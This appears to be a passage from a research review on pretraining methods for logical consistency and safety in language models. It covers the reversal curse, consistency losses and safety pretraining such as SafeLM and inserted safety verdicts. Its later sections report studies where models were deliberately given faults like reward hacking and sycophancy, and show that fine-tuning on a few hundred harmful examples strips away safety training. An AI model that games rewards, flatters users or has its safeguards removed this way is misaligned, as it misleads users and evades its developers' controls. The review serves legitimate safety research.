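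They did measure the effect of a related method after post-training for mathematics and science. A Llama 3 8B base model first learned to insert written-out reasoning into ordinary text, with a judge rewarding reasoning that helped the model predict what came next. After the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, this model averaged 38.4% on five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 16.5% for a model that had first trained on the raw text and 12.0% for one with no midtraining. Early training with a judge can therefore have a lasting benefit when post-training builds on the same skill. Ordinary post-training may not build on truthfulness, particularly if its graders reward confident guesses.

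## Logical consistency: penalising contradictions and training on proofs

The methods described so far deal with one question or passage at a time. A model may contradict itself in answers to different users on different days, so a judge that reads a single continuation can miss the contradiction. Removing contradictions requires training that links several predictions, by adding a penalty for contradictions or by using text that shows how one statement follows from another.

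### What consistency requires

| Rule | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A statement and its negation cannot both be true | Agreeing that a whale is a mammal and that a whale is not a mammal |
| Implication | Accepting A means accepting whatever follows from A | Agreeing that a golden retriever is a dog but denying that it is a mammal |
| Symmetry | Some relations hold in both directions | Agreeing that Peru borders Ecuador but denying that Ecuador borders Peru |
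| Paraphrase | Rewording a question should not change the answer | Giving Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace but Paris as the city where she was born |

Pretrained models often break such rules. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They estimated how likely each model was to treat a word as an acceptable continuation, then combined the estimates into the probability that its predictions obeyed a rule. A model passed an example if it did better than one that gave every statement a probability of 0.5. On negation, the models passed only 16–23% of the examples.

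Larger models did worse on implication. Gemma 3's pass rate fell from 79.7% with 270 million parameters to 45.2% with 12 billion, and the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families showed the same trend. The larger models tended to give the specific statement (a golden retriever is a dog) more probability than the general one (it is a mammal). This may reflect writing habits more than knowledge, since people seldom call a golden retriever a mammal and a better language model will predict that. Richardson and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to allow for this, but a test based on next words can't fully separate what a model would assert from what people usually write.

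### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" often fails when a question requires "B is A". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, with 30 paraphrases of each. When the name came before the description in training, the largest version correctly answered 50.0% of questions that gave the name and asked for the description, but none that gave the description and asked for the name. In the latter case, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. When the description came first in training, it correctly answered 96.7% of questions in the same order and 0.1% in the reverse order. Adding other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn the pattern, did not help.

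The team also asked GPT-4, then a leading model, to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time. The team then reversed the question for the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs, and GPT-4 could name the child in only 33% of them. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

Models reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in retrieving facts from training, as it did for the biographies of invented people. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this with controlled experiments, attributing the failures to word order in training and finding no sign that models misunderstand inverse relations. A fair test must use the right inverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points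 out. The reverse of "Mary is Tom's mother" is "Tom is Mary's child", and swapping the names would produce a false statement.

The curse is therefore more a gap in recall than a contradiction. A model does not contradict itself if it names Cruise's mother and then says it doesn't know who her son is.

### Training on text in both directions

A next-token model is trained to predict the end of a sentence from its beginning. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also trains it in the other direction by using every document twice, once as written and once reversed. In "Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer", reversing word by word turns the mother's name into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which doesn't teach the model to produce the name in its normal order. The team therefore tried keeping names intact, which gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Cruise".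 Another version, which takes less compute, cuts the text into random segments and reverses their order.

They pretrained models of 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The reverse-trained models were trained on one trillion tokens in each direction. The second column below shows how often a model named the celebrity child of a given parent at least once in ten attempts.

| Pretraining | Child named | Average on standard benchmarks |
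|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 trillion tokens | 3.9% | 49.4 |
| Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | 3.2% | 47.5 |
| Reversed, some names kept intact | 10.4% | 47.6 |
| Reversed in random segments | 6.6% | 48.8 |

For the same compute, keeping some names intact more than doubled recall, and using random segments raised it by about 70%, but recall was very low to begin with. Both versions also scored slightly worse on standard benchmarks than ordinary training on 2 trillion tokens. The team kept names intact in only 5% of the reversed text because finding them is slow, so keeping them intact in more of it might improve the results.

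Gains in fine-tuning were much larger. On invented facts that put the name first, training on random segments raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 0% to 99.0% in the reverse direction. Other fine-tuning changes also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports a gain of about 70 points for Llama from an objective that uses context on both sides of a word. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% by changing only the data (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*).

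A model can answer reversed questions without having learned to infer one direction from the other. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore facts of the form "A is B" with parts hidden. The models could answer reversed questions only when training sometimes hid A, which forced them to predict it from B. When training never hid A, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three datasets where the team could run the comparison.

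The team then looked at the models' internal states. In the next-token model, a simple classifier could not tell whether the step from one fact to another led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The model seems to store the two directions as separate facts, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated link. If it does store them separately, reversed text adds missing facts without making the model more logical, and correcting a fact in one direction might leave the other unchanged.

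In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) tested whether BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, could learn logical rules. They pretrained it from scratch on artificial facts and, for each rule, withheld some of the facts that followed from others in the training text. BERT supplied 98.4% of the missing facts for symmetry and 80.5% for implication, but only 20.5% for negation and almost none that required combining two facts.

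The high score for symmetry was misleading, because BERT treated every relation as symmetric. Even after the researchers added relations that clearly ran in one direction, BERT reversed the fact in about 85% of new examples of those relations. A model trained this way on real text might conclude that if Anna employs Ben, Ben employs Anna.

### Turning a rule into a loss

Another approach is to write the rule into the quantity that training minimises. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, replace true and false with probabilities. Under one standard translation, "A implies B" holds to the degree min(1, P(B)/P(A)). Taking the negative logarithm gives the penalty

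L = max(0, log P(A) − log P(B))

If a model gives statement A, "this is a dog", a probability of 0.9 and statement B, "this is a mammal", a probability of 0.6, the penalty is log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. The penalty is zero when P(B) is at least as high as P(A). When each statement implies the other, the penalty is |log P(A) − log P(B)|.

The semantic loss takes a different route. It treats the statements as independent, adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false that obey the rule, and takes the negative logarithm. A statement and its negation obey the rule when exactly one of them is true, so

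L = −log [P(A)(1 − P(¬A)) + (1 − P(A)) P(¬A)]

where ¬A means "not A". If the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.7, the loss is −log(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = −log 0.38 = 0.97.

Training on the semantic loss alone pushes a model towards certainty, whether or not the evidence justifies it, and could damage the calibration that pretraining provides. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 70% and its negation 30%. These probabilities are coherent, but the loss is still −log(0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.54. It reaches zero only when one statement has a probability of 1 and the other 0. The implication penalty doesn't have this problem, since it is zero whenever the two probabilities are equal.

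Neither loss favours the truth. In the dog example, training can remove the penalty by raising P(mammal) to 0.9 or by lowering P(dog) to 0.6.

### What the penalties achieved

Li and colleagues tested their penalties on a BERT model they had fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, but about 60% of the pairs that BERT labelled contradictory in at least one order received a different label in the other. Training with all the penalties reduced this to 25.5%. As a share of all pairs, these inconsistencies fell from 19.3% to 1.1%. Accuracy on two standard test sets hardly changed.

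Much of the fall from 19.3% to 1.1% came from BERT labelling more pairs neutral, which automatically avoids many contradictions. In one run of 100,000 pairs, neutral labels rose from 60,473 before the extra training to 83,670 afterwards, while contradiction labels fell from 18,679 to 4,685. Neutral was probably often the correct label, since the sentences were randomly chosen image captions on similar topics.

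The problem is clearer in chains of three sentences. If the first sentence entails the second and the second contradicts the third, the first must contradict the third. BERT broke this rule in 49.6% of the cases where it applied, and in 46.5% after training. The large improvements came on rules that forbid one label without requiring another, which a neutral label satisfies.

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, used the semantic loss to fine-tune Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. They trained it on facts about seven entities and tested it on facts about 85 others. A separate list of implications connected the facts, such as "if something is a flower, it is mortal". The table gives the share of implications that the model's answers satisfied when it labelled the premise true, and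 the F1 score, which measures how well it identified the true statements (1 is perfect).

| Training data | Method | Implications obeyed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Premises only | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Premises only | Semantic loss | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 5% of all facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 5% of all facts | Semantic loss | 0.92 | 0.81 |
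| 75% of all facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 75% of all facts | Semantic loss | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The comparison on premises alone flatters the method. Only about a tenth of the facts were true, and the ordinarily fine-tuned model learned to call nearly everything false. The semantic loss also had access to the implications, which ordinary fine-tuning did not. When the premise A is a known fact, Calanzone and colleagues require both A and B to be true, so the loss becomes

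L = −log [P(A) P(B)] = −log P(A) − log P(B)

This is the ordinary next-token loss for answering yes to both questions. A developer could probably get much of the same benefit by using a program to apply the rules and adding the conclusions to the training text. That would explain why the advantage disappeared once ordinary fine-tuning covered most of the facts.

Richardson and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such penalties could replace next-token training. They measure a rule's strictness by the share of true-or-false combinations it excludes. An implication excludes one combination in four, which is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, and negation excludes half, which is 1 bit. Next-token training on a passage of 500 tokens requires 500 predictions to hold at once, which is 500 bits by the same measure. Logical rules may be more useful for choosing or weighting training examples than as the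 main objective, but the team leaves training at scale to future work.

### Training on proofs

A model can also learn from text that applies logical rules correctly, which programs can produce in unlimited amounts. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) uses a program that picks a conclusion, such as "Q or P", and works backwards through a library of 247 rules. One rule allows this conclusion if G implies Q, F implies P, and either G or F is true. The program can then derive each of these premises from others in the same way. It renames the symbols to create variants and puts the steps in order from premises to conclusion. The model is then trained to write the next step.

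The team first trained a model of 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of proofs. They then discarded the parts tied to the logical symbols and pretrained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of web text. The final model averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks, such as word formation and reading comprehension, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the web text alone. This comparison favours symbolic training, because the team kept only tasks on which at least one model with such training had reached 80%. Prediction of ordinary text improved by only 1%, and the team did not test whether the model contradicted itself less.

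Generated problems may also need fewer steps than the proofs they were built from, because a solver who knows that A implies B and B implies C can go straight from A to C. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) found that five-step problems in FLD×2, a widely used style of corpus, had only about two steps that every proof had to include. They built problems in which every step is necessary, but at a given depth this made little difference to what models learned. Varying the problems helped more, and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did better on unfamiliar benchmarks after training on mixed depths and kinds of problem than after training on the same amount of FLD×2-style data. Training only on deep proofs made models decline to answer too often.

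Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on synthetic problems that combine logic and arithmetic raised its score by 10.2 points on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in ordinary English, according to *LogiNumSynth* (2025). Developers also add worked reasoning before instruction tuning, during pretraining and continued pretraining, as *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) tests this in pretraining and finds that the advantage over a base model without such data grows with the data's diversity and quality. Better reasoning may reduce contradictions within one answer, but it is a different skill from giving compatible answers in separate conversations.

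| Work | Training | Largest model | Stage | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassner and colleagues | Artificial facts that follow rules | BERT-base | From scratch | Inferring missing facts |
| Golovneva and colleagues | Reversed text | 1.4B | From scratch | Recall in reverse |
| Cheng and colleagues | Proofs | 254M | From scratch | Language skills |
| Li and colleagues | Logical penalties | BERT-base | Fine-tuning | Contradictions |
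| Calanzone and colleagues | Semantic loss | 770M | Fine-tuning | Contradictions and accuracy |
| *LogiNumSynth* | Logic and arithmetic problems | 1.7B | Fine-tuning | Reasoning |
| Juran and colleagues | Proofs | 8B | Further training | Reasoning |

The direct evidence that training can reduce contradictions thus comes from fine-tuning two small models. The runs from scratch are also small, and none included a logical penalty or an evaluation after the usual post-training. It is unknown whether a large model pretrained for consistency would remain consistent after post-training.

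### Consistently wrong

Even perfect consistency would leave most of the problem of truthfulness unsolved. A model can answer ten unrelated yes-or-no questions and their negations in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways without contradicting itself, but only one of those sets of answers is entirely true. If some answers implied others, fewer sets would be consistent, but consistency still wouldn't identify the true one.

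Kassner and colleagues saw this in models trained on ordinary text. When they asked which of two countries was larger and then reversed the question, the more consistent of their two models gave 54 consistent answers and 99 inconsistent ones. Only 23 of the 54 were correct.

Consistency checks are more useful for finding errors than for correcting them. If one of a model's answers is that a drug is safe for children and another is that it is not, at least one is wrong, and a developer can detect the conflict without knowing which. Training the contradiction away without outside evidence hides this sign of a problem and may leave the error in place.

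### When consistency training entrenches a fault

Consistency training rewards a model for behaving consistently across rewordings of a prompt, repeated samples or misleading additions to the prompt. The method requires few resources because the model's own answers serve as the targets. If those answers are bad, however, the model may learn to give them more reliably.

Africa and Mani tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 models, each with one of four faults, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. For example, to create sycophancy, they trained models to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and the models then confirmed wrong answers too.

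Two of the methods pair a plain prompt with a version containing a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to respond to the second prompt as it did to the first. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's internal states to match across the two prompts. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often the fault appeared and, in brackets, the share of 20 runs in which it became less common.

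| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training) | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

Both methods greatly reduced the first two faults. ACT clearly increased sycophancy, while the result for BCT could be due to chance. The other five methods, which train the model on answers it has generated and selected or revised, also increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

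Africa and Mani suggest that the difference depends on how stable a fault is. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, so enforcing consistency strengthened that pattern. Reward hacking took many forms, and two models' answers to the same prompts differed about ten times as much as they did for sycophancy.

A control experiment supports part of this explanation. Training models on one unselected answer to each prompt reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7). Having the model revise its answer first raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. Some of the reduction in reward hacking therefore came just from retraining on the model's own text, while selecting or revising answers seems to have increased sycophancy.

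These results come from models in which researchers deliberately installed faults, all the consistency training was fine-tuning, and effects varied widely between runs. In exploratory single runs on 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased after consistency training, so the pattern may change with model size. The outcome also depends on how well the model behaves before training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that consistency training reduced several kinds of misalignment in instruction-tuned models that already answered plain prompts well, although some versions of the training made particular problems worse.

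The starting model matters most for proposals to move consistency training earlier. In Africa and Mani's experiments with Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in faulty models built from a base model, but had almost no effect (−0.2) in those built from an instruction-tuned model. They recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training. Consistency training during pretraining would reverse that order, unless the pretraining data had already taught the model good behaviour.

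## Safety labels, rewritten text and inserted safety checks

Consistency training can entrench a model's existing bad habits, so what the model learned in pretraining matters. Deleting harmful text is the simplest way to improve the pretraining data, but it also removes useful facts, and a model trained without any harmful text may fail to recognize a harmful request. Several teams have therefore kept the information and changed how it appears, by labelling harmful passages, rewriting them or adding a safety verdict after them.

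### Good and bad tokens

Much of this research builds on *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The team wanted models to avoid offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks a standard style guide. Despite the paper's title, an automatic scorer rated the training text, not people. It gave each sentence or line of code a score R, which was higher for better text. For offensive language, R was minus a classifier's estimated probability that the sentence was toxic.

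The team compared five ways of using these scores. In the table, x is a sentence or line, P(x) is its probability given the text before it, t is a threshold, and α and β are adjustable settings.

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Filtering | −log P(x), after dropping documents whose average R is below t |
| Conditional training | −log P(c, x), where c is a "good" token if R ≥ t and a "bad" token otherwise |
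| Unlikelihood training | −log P(x) if R > t, otherwise −α Σ log(1 − P(x_j)) over the tokens x_j |
| Reward-weighted regression | −exp(R/β) · log P(x) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | −exp((R − V)/β) · log P(x), where V is the model's own estimate of R |

Unlikelihood training penalizes a model for predicting the tokens of a bad sentence. With α = 1, the penalty is −log 0.1 = 2.30 for a token the model gives a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 for a token it gives a probability of 0.1. The two regression methods still train the model to imitate bad text, but they give that text less weight. With β = 1, reward-weighted regression gives a sentence with a toxicity of 0.9 a weight of exp(−0.9) = 0.41, compared with 1 for a harmless sentence.

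Conditional training uses all the text at full weight. If a forum thread contains a polite sentence, an insult and another polite sentence, the training text has the good token before each polite sentence and the bad token before the insult. The model learns to write insults, but also learns that they follow the bad token. When the model is in use, the developer starts its text with the good token. The model can therefore learn vocabulary and facts from bad text without normally writing like it.

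Korbak and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity of 4,096 generated texts was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the generated texts, so part of this 13-fold drop may reflect toxic text that the classifier fails to detect.

Conditional training was the only method that gave one of the best available trade-offs between good behaviour and general ability on all three tasks. Filtering produced better code style but reduced general ability the most on two of the tasks. The regression methods improved behaviour only slightly, and unlikelihood training worked well only against toxicity. No method gave full protection, and scores were still getting worse after ten rounds of adversarial prompts.

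The team also tested whether the same feedback works as well later. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of training and applied the feedback to roughly the remaining text. On personal information, where lower is better, the score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback in about the last tenth. (The paper attaches a figure of 3.3 billion tokens to the last result, but its description of the experiment implies about 300 million.)

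The models that received feedback later also received less of it, so these results don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. They do suggest that a small amount of feedback at the end is a poor substitute for feedback throughout. Even a tenth of training is far more than most developers use for post-training. However, none of the models went through the usual post-training. The team tried reinforcement learning in place of the late feedback but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

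### Rewriting what a filter would delete

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with several changes to the text. The resulting models, called SafeLM, have 1.7 billion parameters. The team first used two classifiers to score each document's harm from 0 (safe) to 5, and kept the higher score. This catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to keep their facts but explain the context and the harm. For example, it turned a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens. This team rewrote everything before training and trained on it with the ordinary next-token loss, whereas Tan and colleagues ran their rewriter inside the training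 loop.

The team turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They also turned these conversations into articles that taught the same moral lessons, which they called moral education.

Finally, the team inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random points in harmful text, at about 5% of token positions. The tag serves as a warning, unlike Korbak and colleagues' good token, which is used to steer what a model writes. During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations. At each step it discards the half for which the model gives the tag the highest probability of appearing next, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

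All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning on general conversations and two safety datasets. For the models pretrained with tags, a small part of the safety data also contained tags.

Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts for which a model produces harmful content. Before post-training, the rate was 44% for an ordinary base model and 11% for a safety-pretrained one. After post-training, it was close to zero for both. When the team then fine-tuned the post-trained models on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful, the rate rose to 38.8% for the ordinary model and 8.4% for the model trained with the full method.

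The table shows the rate after the mathematics fine-tuning as the team added each change in turn.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Training only on safe documents was slightly worse than changing nothing. In the paper's results, moral education brought the smallest improvement, 5.1 points, although the paper credits it with the largest. The largest improvement, 11.6 points, came with the tags and SafeBeam. That protection depends on whoever runs the model also running SafeBeam, and a developer who releases the weights can't make them do so.

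The team also compared adding tags during pretraining with adding them only in fine-tuning. After the mathematics problems, the attack success rate was about 8% with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags only in fine-tuning. The timing of the tags may not explain the whole difference, because the 8% appears to belong to the full method, while the other model had ordinary pretraining without the rewritten text or the refusals.

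Refusal conversations are also effectively post-training data, and SafeLM was trained on them throughout pretraining. A developer might get a similar benefit by adding them in midtraining or by mixing a few into every later round of fine-tuning. These options would need much less compute, but *Safety Pretraining* does not compare them with the full method.

### Rewriting for a language with less text

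Rewriting also keeps text that developers might otherwise delete, which matters more in languages with limited training data. Liang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs*, had GPT-4 rewrite 10,000 passages, correcting the language and removing advertisements and culturally offensive content while keeping the information. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these examples and used it to rewrite 10 billion tokens of Arabic web text.

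They then continued pretraining Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, first on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text in several languages and then on the rewritten Arabic. On AraTrust, a test of truthfulness, ethics and safety in Arabic, the smaller model's score rose from 54.98 to 55.94 and the larger model's from 60.54 to 63.41. The starting scores are from the original Llama 3 models, so the ordinary text could explain these small gains.

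A better-controlled experiment trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 12 billion tokens of either original or rewritten text, then applied supervised fine-tuning to both versions with the same 50,000 examples. GPT-4 judged the answers of the model trained on rewritten text less harmful and more helpful. Training on original text and then rewritten text worked better still, but that model also had more training in total.

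The rewriting may have helped partly by making the text clearer. Scores from an automatic moderation tool fell by only 17–32%, depending on the type of harm, and the rewritten text was easier for Llama 3 to predict. Tan and colleagues' safety score also rose when the judge rewarded only quality.

Liang and colleagues also compared their method with preference training. On four tests of knowledge and Arab culture, Llama 3 averaged 48.5 after SFT and 50.0 after SFT and DPO. The model with continued pretraining averaged 54.1 after SFT and 53.2 after SFT and DPO. They warn that the comparison is unfair because the methods used very different amounts of data. The tests also don't measure safety, so the results give little evidence about whether early training can replace DPO.

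Rewriting was expensive. It took 48 hours, while pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model took one day.

### When to introduce safety data

SafeLM received its safety data from the first step of training. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on SafeLM, tested introducing such data later in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. Until then, each model was trained only on safe text, and a fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout. Post-training again consisted of supervised fine-tuning on general conversations and the same two safety datasets.

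The safest starting point depended on how the models generated text. With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest both before and after post-training, and a start at around 20% was the safest after further fine-tuning on mathematics. With SafeBeam, the model that started at 0% was the safest at all three stages. But under stronger adversarial prompts, the SafeBeam models that started at 20% or 60% were safer.

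Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs a basic grasp of language before safety data can teach it more than superficial cues. But SafeBeam needs accurate predictions of the tag, which improve with practice. Some evidence supports the idea that practice helps, because a simple classifier could separate safe from unsafe text most easily in the internal states of the model that had seen tags from the start. The team did not directly test whether a model needs a basic grasp of language first.

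An earlier start also meant more safety data. The model that started at 0% trained on the safety mixture for all 600 billion tokens, and the one that started at 60% for 240 billion. More safety data did not always give a safer model, so the amount alone can't explain the results. The differences could be partly random, because the error bars for attack success reflect repeated sampling of answers, not repeated pretraining runs.

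Every model in the experiment that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, and none started in the last few percent, where midtraining takes place. The experiment therefore can't show whether the effects of early safety data last after the data stops, or whether adding safety data only in that final stretch would be enough.

### A verdict after every hundred words

Filtering and rewriting are both meant to make the training text safe. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that safe text isn't enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into harmful answers. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, teaches the model to check its own writing.

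The team splits each document into passages of up to about 100 words, breaking a sentence only if it is too long to fit. Qwen3Guard, a 0.6-billion-parameter safety classifier, judges each passage, and a program inserts the verdict directly after it. The verdict is either "Safe", or "Unsafe" plus a type of harm, such as violence. After an unsafe verdict, the program also inserts the token that ends a text. The model learns to predict the text, verdicts and end tokens with the ordinary next-token loss, so it learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if the verdict is unsafe.

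SafeLM's tags appear at random points in harmful text, sometimes before the sentence that makes it harmful. The regular verdicts always refer to the passage before them and need no special search procedure when the model is in use.

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning also need verdicts in the same format, because otherwise the model would learn to leave them out. Each answer opens with a verdict on the user's request and has another after each passage.

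### Harmful answers from harmless facts

To test the claim about combining facts, Li, Tang and colleagues built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented outcomes, some of them harmful. A program decides which drugs cause which outcomes. Users may always ask what a drug does, since patients need to know about side effects, but it is unacceptable to ask which drug would cause a harmful outcome.

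The team trained models of 135 million parameters from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of text about this world, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach them to answer acceptable questions and refuse harmful ones. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers when attacked, both in normal use and after fine-tuning on harmless examples.

| Pretraining text | Attacked in use | After harmless fine-tuning |
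|---|---|---|
| Statements of how to cause harm deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| The same statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All harmful outcomes deleted | near 0% | near 0% |
| Statements of how to cause harm deleted, verdicts inserted | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The first model's training data contained no direct statement of which drug causes a given harm, but the model could often infer this from descriptions of each drug's side effects. Rewriting did worse than deletion, probably because a warning still names the drug. But the rewriting here used a template and included none of SafeLM's refusals or moral education, so the experiment tested a weaker method than SafeLM's.

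Deleting every harmful outcome stopped almost all the attacks but cut accuracy on acceptable questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. With inserted verdicts, accuracy was 75.00%. The drop after deletion may not reflect a general loss of capability, because one of the three types of acceptable question asks about harmful side effects, which the model had no way to learn. If the three types count equally, getting every question of that type wrong would by itself lower accuracy from 73.46% to about 49%. The loss still matters, because a medical assistant that knows nothing about side effects would be of little use.

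The first model's success in working backwards is surprising given the reversal curse, but MedSafetyWorld may make reversal easier. Some of its text mentions a drug and an outcome together without saying that one causes the other. If these sentences sometimes put the outcome first, the model could have learned the harmful direction from them. It is therefore unclear how often a model trained on real text would produce harmful answers from harmless facts.

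### What early verdicts add to fine-tuning

For the main experiment, the team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Post-training was limited to supervised fine-tuning, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. It used half of a mixture based on the English part of Tülu 3's data, which includes safety examples. The team put verdicts in one stage, both or neither, then attacked the models with three sets of harmful requests. The table shows how often the models complied.

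| Stages with verdicts | DirectHarm4 | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Verdicts in pretraining helped only when combined with fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, they did not improve results on any of the three sets, and the model did much worse on AdvBench. Fine-tuning alone produced 82–89% of the total improvement, and adding verdicts in pretraining removed 41–79% of the remaining failures.

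Including verdicts in the pretraining data made more difference in MedSafetyWorld than in the web text experiments. Two versions of the attack succeeded 44.2% and 25.6% of the time when only the fine-tuning data contained verdicts, but 7.6% and 3.6% of the time when the pretraining data contained them too. The smaller model and narrow subject may partly explain why the effect was larger.

The model with early verdicts also detected 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% when the verdicts appeared only in fine-tuning, although it raised slightly more false alarms. Qwen3Guard, which supplied the verdicts, detected 91.3% in a similar test. Since the model almost matched Qwen3Guard, better verdicts would probably require a better classifier.

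Frequent checks generally worked best. In models of 360 million parameters, attacks on HEx-PHI succeeded 21.2% of the time with a check every 100 words, 27.0% with one every 200 and 39.4% with one every 300. The rate was lower, at 33.0%, with a check every 1,000 words, so spacing checks further apart didn't always make attacks more successful.

Models with both early verdicts and matching fine-tuning remained the most robust at all four sizes tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. However, larger models with verdicts only in fine-tuning were better at recognizing harm than smaller ones, and the gap narrowed. The team suggests that larger models may need verdicts only in a later part of pretraining, which would make the method much cheaper.

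### Comparison with SafeLM

The baseline, SafeLM and the model with verdicts each refused nearly all direct harmful requests. The model with verdicts resisted attacks best. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the baseline and SafeLM complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, SafeLM with SafeBeam complied with more than 60%, and the model with verdicts complied with 7.0%.

SafeLM had six times as much pretraining text and different post-training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the pretraining method. The 7.0% attack success rate also depends on the developer controlling both the fine-tuning service and the model's use. The team mixed about 30 of each model's original fine-tuning examples into the customer's data. For the model with verdicts, they also started each answer with the marker that opens a verdict. Without these two measures, that model's attack success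 rate was 79.5% instead of 7.0% after harmful fine-tuning, and 20.8% instead of zero after fine-tuning on mathematics.

Fine-tuning on only 330 harmful requests and answers largely undid the protection, even though the model had been trained to give verdicts throughout 100 billion tokens. This counts against the view that behaviour learned from a large amount of text is hard to remove. The model may have kept its knowledge of what is unsafe and only stopped checking for it. That would explain why a single marker at the start of each answer helps so much, but it gives no security to a developer who releases the weights.

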